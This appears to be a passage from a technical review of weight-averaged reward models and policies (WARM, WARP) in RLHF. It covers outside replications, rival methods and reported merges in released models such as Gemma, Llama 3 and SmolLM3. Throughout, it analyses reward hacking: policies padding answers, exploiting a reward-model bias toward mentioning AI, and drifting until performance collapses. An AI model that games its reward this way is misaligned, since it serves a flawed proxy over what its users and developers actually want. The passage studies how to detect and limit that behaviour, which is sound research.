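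New labels helped only partly. In each of five rounds, the team collected answers from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the new pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model. The share of pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned AI fell from 41% to 17%. By the fifth round, PPO increased the bias much more slowly, but the policy's win rate also improved more slowly.

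The likely reason is that the best policy mentioned AI in nearly every answer. By the fifth round, both answers contained the keyword in 65% of the pairs, and comparing two such answers cannot show that the keyword is unwanted. New preference data can correct a shared error only if it compares answers that contain the error with good answers that don't, like the keyword-free answers that GPT-4.1 usually preferred in the matched pairs.

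### WARM as a baseline for rival methods

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, ran WARM with six reward models. Their own method, EPPO, modifies PPO by lowering the reward in proportion to how far the policy's "energy loss" has moved from its value in the SFT model. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering the policy's last layer, minus the same sum for the activations leaving it. It grew during reinforcement learning and was especially large for answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking.

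They tested the methods on Llama3-8B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for conversation and the Reddit TL;DR data for summaries. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost against policies trained in other ways. The rest were ties. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions from outside the training data.

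| EPPO's opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76–7 | 78–10 | 68–12 | 66–13 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 | 57–18 |
| Ensemble of five, mean score | 64–9 | 66–11 | 57–16 | 52–20 |
| WARM, six reward models | 56–11 | 57–15 | 53–19 | 43–23 |

The table shows that EPPO beat WARM on all four tests. On each test, EPPO beat the single reward model and the mean ensemble by a larger margin, which suggests that WARM did better than both, though this is only a rough comparison.

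Of the results here, the summarization column comes closest to an outside check of WARM's original reinforcement-learning result. It uses the same task and the same number of averaged models, but the preference labels came from people and the judge was unrelated to the labellers. EPPO's margin was 53 points over the single reward model but only 20 over WARM, which supports the claim that WARM improves on a single reward model. Agreement with PaLM-L's preferences cannot explain this difference.

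Miao and colleagues also looked for reward hacking with an InfoRM-based detector, which flags answers whose internal representations lie far from those of the SFT model's answers. Training with WARM or the ensembles led to fewer flagged answers than training with the single reward model, but did not eliminate them. This agrees with the original finding that WARM delays reward hacking without preventing it.

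Much of the same team ran WARM again for a longer paper on InfoRM, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). They used four base models and four test sets, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The next table shows InfoRM's margin over each opponent (its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses), averaged over the four test sets.

| Base model | Single reward model | Single with KL penalty | Mean ensemble | WARM |
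|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 50 | 25 | 36 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 61 | 30 | 21 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 15 | 22 | 42 |
| Llama3-8B | 44 | 23 | 32 | 42 |

WARM again did better than the single reward model on average, although it did worse in three of the sixteen comparisons. InfoRM's margin over WARM was larger than its margin over the mean ensemble in all sixteen, so WARM did worse than the ensemble, the opposite of the result in the energy-loss paper.

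The disagreement is clearest for Llama3-8B, which appears in both papers with the same reward-model data and three of the same test sets. On those three sets, EPPO's margin was 7 to 13 points smaller over WARM than over the ensemble, while InfoRM's was 5 to 16 points larger. Different random seeds or training prompts may explain the disagreement. Margins against a third method are also an unreliable way to rank two others, and a direct comparison between WARM and the ensemble would have been more informative. The original WARM experiments never used an ensemble of more than two models, so the energy-loss paper's comparison of five models with six could have provided missing evidence. These two papers do not settle which method gives the better reward.

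Both papers probably understate how well WARM can perform. Their main comparisons treat the KL penalty as a separate method and apparently don't combine it with WARM, whereas Ramé and colleagues always used a penalty and found that its best strength depended on the reward model. In the InfoRM paper, a single reward model with a KL penalty had a better average than WARM for every base model. That advantage came from the two test sets about harmful requests. On the other two, WARM was ahead in six of eight comparisons.

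Miao and colleagues may also have tuned the methods unevenly in their energy-loss experiments. They tried eight strengths for their own penalty, five for the KL penalty and three settings for one of the ensemble rules. For WARM, they state only that they averaged six models, as its inventors recommended. The original WARM procedure also varied the training settings and selected the best models.

The InfoRM paper reports that its method beat WARM on every base model and test set, but WARM did better in experiments by Hahm and colleagues. There, the policy trained with WARM won more than 90% of comparisons with its starting point, and the one trained with InfoRM won 64%. The tampered data may account for much of the difference between the two groups' results.

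Newer comparisons often omit WARM. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) name four baselines for their method, none of which averages weights: a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, an ensemble that penalises disagreement, and two methods that discourage the policy from exploiting unreliable rewards.

Their method could still be useful alongside WARM, which gives up the information about disagreement that an ensemble provides. It samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their mean score from each score. The sign of the result A, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Ono and colleagues then compute

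Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the vector of features that enters the reward model's last layer and h̄ is its mean over the sampled answers. Δ is the smallest change in the last layer's weights that would flip the sign of A. If A = 0.6 and the distance is 2, a change of length 0.3 is enough. Training then gives less weight to answers with a small Δ.

This method needs only one reward model with a linear last layer, so a developer could apply it to a merged reward model. But it would probably not catch a bias like the one for "AI", because a reward model that has firmly learned a bias gives the affected answers a large advantage, which tends to make Δ large.

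### Moving and interpolated references

Outside work bearing on WARP mostly concerns its moving anchor. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, propose a method called DAR, whose reference combines the initial policy π₀ with the current policy π_t:

π_ref is proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α)

DAR mixes log-probabilities, whereas WARP's anchor is an average of weights. DAR also gives the initial policy a constant share α of the target it pulls the policy towards, while WARP's anchor soon contains almost nothing of the initial policy.

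A short calculation shows what that share does. Suppose the reward r stays fixed and every update reaches the exact optimum for the current reference. After t updates, apart from a constant for each prompt,

log(π_t / π₀) = (r / β) · (1 − (1 − α)^t) / α

As t grows, the right-hand side approaches r / (αβ), the solution of ordinary RLHF with a fixed reference and a penalty of αβ. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, values that He and colleagues used in their ablations, that penalty would be 0.005. In this idealised case, DAR ends at the same policy as ordinary RLHF with a weaker penalty, so any advantage must come from the path it takes during training. With α = 0, the right-hand side becomes t · r / β and grows without limit, as it can with WARP's anchor.

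The run with α = 0 is therefore the most relevant to WARP. As He and colleagues lowered α, the policy's performance improved and its answers became longer. At α = 0, the answers were needlessly long and 8% never reached an end marker, which the team describes as reward hacking. WARP's policies also wrote longer answers as they moved away from the SFT model. The DAR result supports the idea that a moving reference allows more reward, but also suggests that something has to restrain the policy. In WARP, only the interpolation after training does so.

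He and colleagues also plot reward against KL for several values of β, and DAR's front lies above those of the other online RLHF algorithms on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. But the horizontal axis does not measure the same thing for every method. For DAR, it shows the mixed penalty

α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

With α = 0.1, a policy with a KL of 100 from the initial policy and 1 from the current one would appear at 10.9. The plot therefore cannot show that DAR earns more reward at the same distance from the initial policy. WARP's fronts do measure reward against that distance. The reward in these plots also comes from the language model whose scores the policies learned to maximise, so the plots, like WARP's, lack a control reward.

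A simpler experiment in the same paper uses PPO with a second KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. On helpfulness prompts, this policy won 58.5% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, or 60.4% when the team also kept PPO's usual limit on the size of each update. With 1,000 prompts, both win rates exceed 50% by much more than sampling error. However, the new objective multiplies the penalty for leaving the initial policy by α, so unless the team adjusted β to compensate, part of the gain may come from weakening that penalty.

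DAR's main results are even harder to attribute to the reference, because DAR also replaces reinforcement learning with a form of supervised fine-tuning that gives better answers more weight. GPT-4-Turbo preferred DAR's answers to those of the initial policy in 92.4% of comparisons, averaged over three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of this lead came from summaries (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two methods were practically level on harmlessness. When He and colleagues kept the mixed reference but used ordinary reinforcement learning, one version became unstable and its reward collapsed.

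These experiments test moving the reference and holding the policy near its starting point during training, but not merging policies from separate runs, interpolating the merged weights, or repeating the whole cycle. He and colleagues also do not name WARP among their baselines.

### The state of replication

No group outside Google DeepMind appears to have published a full replication of WARP. The merges by Hu and colleagues resemble only its last step, but with the pre-trained weights in place of the SFT weights. Evidence for the parts that use the most compute, merging several RLHF policies with SLERP and then repeating the procedure, still comes only from the original experiments.

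The original WARM study also appears to have no open reproduction. Other researchers have built their own versions of WARM as baselines, but none of the tests described here repeats the flipped-label experiment or tracks a control reward as KL grows. Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because Google never released the PaLM models. WARP would be easier to reproduce, since Gemma 7B is open and researchers could choose their own reward model and a stronger one as a control.

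## Reported use in released models

No outside group has replicated WARP in full, but several developers report averaging weights when they train models for release. Google credits WARP for Gemma 2, and both WARM and WARP for Gemma 3. Meta averaged reward models as well as policies for Llama 3. Hugging Face merged models to restore an ability that SmolLM3 had lost. These accounts are mostly short, and hardly any compare the merged model with the models that went into it.

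### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

*Gemma* (2024), Google's first report on the series, describes a way to limit reward hacking in RLHF without weight averaging. The team had a large model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models, and also used the results to tune hyperparameters.

Averaging first appears in *Gemma 2* (2024), which reports averaging the models obtained after each phase of post-training "to improve their overall performance". A later paragraph cites the WARP paper and adds that the averaged models came from running the pipeline with different hyperparameters. This seems closer to a model soup than to WARP, whose runs differed only in prompt order. The report gives no coefficients and does not mention SLERP, an EMA anchor or interpolation towards the starting point, so the citation does not establish that Gemma 2 went through WARP's three stages. The citation is also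 not an independent endorsement, since eight of WARP's ten authors worked on Gemma 2.

Gemma 2's ablations cover distillation, network shape, attention and prompt formatting, but not merging. At all three sizes, the instruction-tuned model scores higher than the pre-trained one on both MMLU and MBPP. For the 9-billion-parameter model, MMLU rises from 71.3 to 72.3 and MBPP from 52.4 to 59.2. Post-training therefore caused no alignment tax on these two tests, but without scores for an unmerged model, the effect of averaging is unknown. Google also switched to a reward model about ten times the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues' findings on reward model size suggest that this change alone could have reduced reward hacking.

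The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the reinforcement-learning phase used "improved versions" of WARM, WARP and BOND, a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling. The stated aim was to improve helpfulness, reasoning and other abilities while minimising harm. Weight-averaged reward models supplied the reward learned from human feedback, while other rewards came from running code and from known answers to mathematics problems. The report does not explain how the methods were improved or how many reward models were averaged, and its ablations again leave out merging.

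Gemma 3 is much better than Gemma 2. At 27 billion parameters, its MATH score rose from 55.6 to 89.0. Its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, went from 1220 to 1338. On the Elo scale, a lead of 118 points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−118/400)) ≈ 66%

Google changed many things at once, including the distillation from a larger instruction-tuned teacher, the kinds of reward and the training data, so the gains are hard to attribute to WARM. WARM probably didn't produce most of the MATH gain, because known answers provided a reward for mathematics problems. The Arena result is more relevant, since people's votes are independent of the proxy reward and a policy far into the collapse that Ramé and colleagues observed would probably not win them. It shows that the whole recipe produced a model people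 like. Some harms of post-training remained, since the recipe also produced the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that Hu and colleagues found to be badly overconfident.

### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports in one sentence that Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or hyperparameters at each of the reward modelling, SFT and DPO stages. The sentence cites earlier work on averaging checkpoints and on model soups, but not WARM, which had appeared six months before. It does not give a reason for the averaging or the coefficients used.

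Meta's averaged reward models closely resemble WARM, but the runs in WARM all use the same preference pairs, whereas some of Meta's used different versions of the data. A bias present in only one version would then affect only some of the reward models, and averaging could weaken it. Whether the versions differed enough for that is unknown.

Llama 3 is a poor test of resistance to reward hacking. It was trained with DPO, which does not maximise a reward model's score, so its policy did not go through the kind of long optimisation against a reward model that ended in collapse in the WARM experiments.

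Meta's choice to average models is stronger evidence that averaging helps if Meta trained several models in order to merge them. If the models already existed from a hyperparameter search, averaging them would be worth doing even for a very small expected gain.

### SmolLM3 and the lost long-context ability

The merge with the clearest published history is in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a post about an open model with 3 billion parameters that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning. Its training went through five steps:

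1. Pre-training on about 11 trillion tokens.
2. Training on another 100 billion tokens to extend the context, the text a model can take in at once, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.
3. Training on reasoning examples, four passes through 35 billion tokens.
4. SFT on about 8 billion tokens, counting repeated passes.
5. Preference training with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO.

After the last step, the model had improved in mathematics, science, coding and chat, but it did worse on RULER, a benchmark for using information in long inputs. The team traced the loss to step 3. It also pointed out that the APO data stopped at 24,000 tokens, so preference training did nothing to maintain the ability on longer texts. Most of the loss was not strictly an alignment tax, because it began before SFT and preference training, but the remedy is the one that Lin and colleagues proposed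 for RLHF.

Hugging Face first averaged the APO checkpoints into a soup and then mixed in an earlier checkpoint that handled long inputs well:

θ_merged = 0.9 · θ_soup + 0.1 · θ_mid

The team calls θ_mid a "mid-training" checkpoint but uses that term for both step 2 and step 3. Since they blame step 3 for the loss, the checkpoint probably comes from step 2 or early in step 3. A share of 0.1 would then undo a tenth of the weight changes from all later training, including SFT and preference training. The team reports that these proportions worked best and that the merged model matched the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens while keeping its performance on a wide range of other tasks.

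The text gives no RULER scores from before or after the merge and no results for other proportions. These would be useful because the reported recovery is surprisingly large. If the RULER score changed linearly between the two models, a 10% share of the earlier checkpoint would recover about 10% of the loss. In the quadratic model of the alignment tax, the loss shrinks to 0.9² = 81% of its original size, so the recovery is 19%, still far below 100%.

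Possible explanations are that the soup had already recovered part of the ability before the second merge, that the original loss was small, or that the score changes very steeply near the fully trained model. The ToxiGen score changed about that steeply in Hu and colleagues' merge of Gemma 3 12B. Given that result, a safety test of the merged SmolLM3 model would have been sensible, but the SmolLM3 post doesn't describe one.

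### Merging models with different strengths

Later reports mostly describe a different use of averaging, in which developers train separate models for separate skills and then merge them. Rewarded soups is based on the same idea, whereas WARP's main experiments merge policies trained on the same reward. Three reports describe merging models this way after reinforcement learning: *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) from the software company ServiceNow, and *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which covers a model that a company hosts for its own use.

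| Model | What the developers merged | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 2, 12B | A policy strong in reasoning and a policy strong in chat | About 0.5 each |
| Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker | Three checkpoints from the SFT and GRPO stages | 30%, 30% and 40% |
| Self-hosted corporate model | Three GRPO policies from one SFT model, in two SLERP steps | 0.8 in the second step |

Of the reported merges, NVIDIA's is the most relevant to the alignment tax. Part of the model's post-training was ordinary RLHF for helpfulness, using GRPO and a learned reward model, and the team noticed a trade-off between chat and reasoning. It then interpolated linearly between two reinforcement-learning checkpoints, trying every share from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and chose a value around 0.5. The report gives scores only for the merged model, which scored 85.4% on the 2024 AIME, against 75.8% for Qwen3-8B,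 and 74 on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, against Qwen3-8B's 78.4. Merging may have lowered the chat score, or the chat policy may have been no better before the merge. The sweep results would show which, but the report omits them.

ServiceNow reports figures for merging, though at the SFT stage. Training on many tasks at once caused interference between them, while training on one domain sometimes helped another. The team therefore trained specialised models on a common core of data with different additions, and averaged them in chosen proportions. It credits this strategy with gains of more than 7% on the 2024 AIME and more than 5% on BFCL-Live, a test of calling software tools. If the first figure means percentage points, it is about two of the 30 AIME problems. The gains reflect specialised training and merging together. The later reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards, so the final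 merge has little bearing on errors in a learned reward model.

The corporate model offers better evidence that separate training was worthwhile, because its developers also tried training on several rewards together. In preliminary experiments, this consistently weakened instruction following, as the policy improved on the other rewards but followed strict constraints less reliably. Long training on a single domain lowered scores on general benchmarks. The developers eventually trained three policies and merged them. The report describes the merge as SLERP "of model weights". If that means the full weights rather than the task vectors, the WARP experiments suggest that the result is almost the same as a plain weighted mean.

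Merging can also cause damage that needs further training to repair. *Command A* (2025), on a model from Cohere, describes a "polishing" phase after specialised models are merged, partly to repair artefacts of the merge and partly to align the model with human preferences. The main preference training comes after averaging, so the merge cannot restore any abilities lost during that training. The developers of the corporate model also tested a short round of SFT after their merge.

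The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in *SEA-LION* (2025), a project for Southeast Asian languages, is a more complicated example. Its developers merged their fine-tuned model with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2, which was already an average. They then gave the merged model preference training and combined the versions from before and after that training with two other models. This final merge includes the before-and-after mix that Lin and colleagues studied, but because it also includes two other models, the effect of that mix can't be isolated from the finished model's scores.

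### Measurements from pre-training

Direct comparisons are easier to find in pre-training, where developers average checkpoints from a single run. They show how much the benefit of averaging can depend on the rest of the training recipe, though they don't involve human preferences or reward models.

For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA compared merged checkpoints with ordinary ones throughout a 25-trillion-token training run. While the learning rate was constant, merging added 2 to 4 points. Over the last 5 trillion tokens, as the learning rate fell, the advantage shrank until merged and ordinary checkpoints scored about the same. A plausible reason is that lowering the learning rate removes much of the same noise as averaging. NVIDIA still chose a merged checkpoint as the base model for alignment.

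Other developers disagree about the value of the final merge. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, with larger weights for later ones, and claims that such merges are consistently stronger than any single checkpoint they include. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains in German from equal and exponentially weighted averages, but uses a single checkpoint as its main base model.

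That last report is valuable because it records a merge the developers decided against. Teams have less reason to write about techniques they dropped, so a list of released models that use averaging will tend to make the method look more reliably useful than it is.

### What an ablation would take

Developers could make the missing comparison between merged policies and their unmerged models with little extra work. The unmerged models already exist, so developers need only evaluate them on the same questions as the merged model. For SmolLM3, this would mean running RULER and a few other tests on the best APO checkpoint, the soup, the earlier checkpoint and the final merge. For a merge after RLHF, developers would also have to test the SFT model.

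Testing WARM within Gemma 3 would be far more expensive, because Google would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with a single reward model and track a control reward in both versions. Scores on finished models can't replace this comparison. MATH checks only the final result, so a policy that has learned to pad its answers can still score higher, even as reward hacking gets worse.
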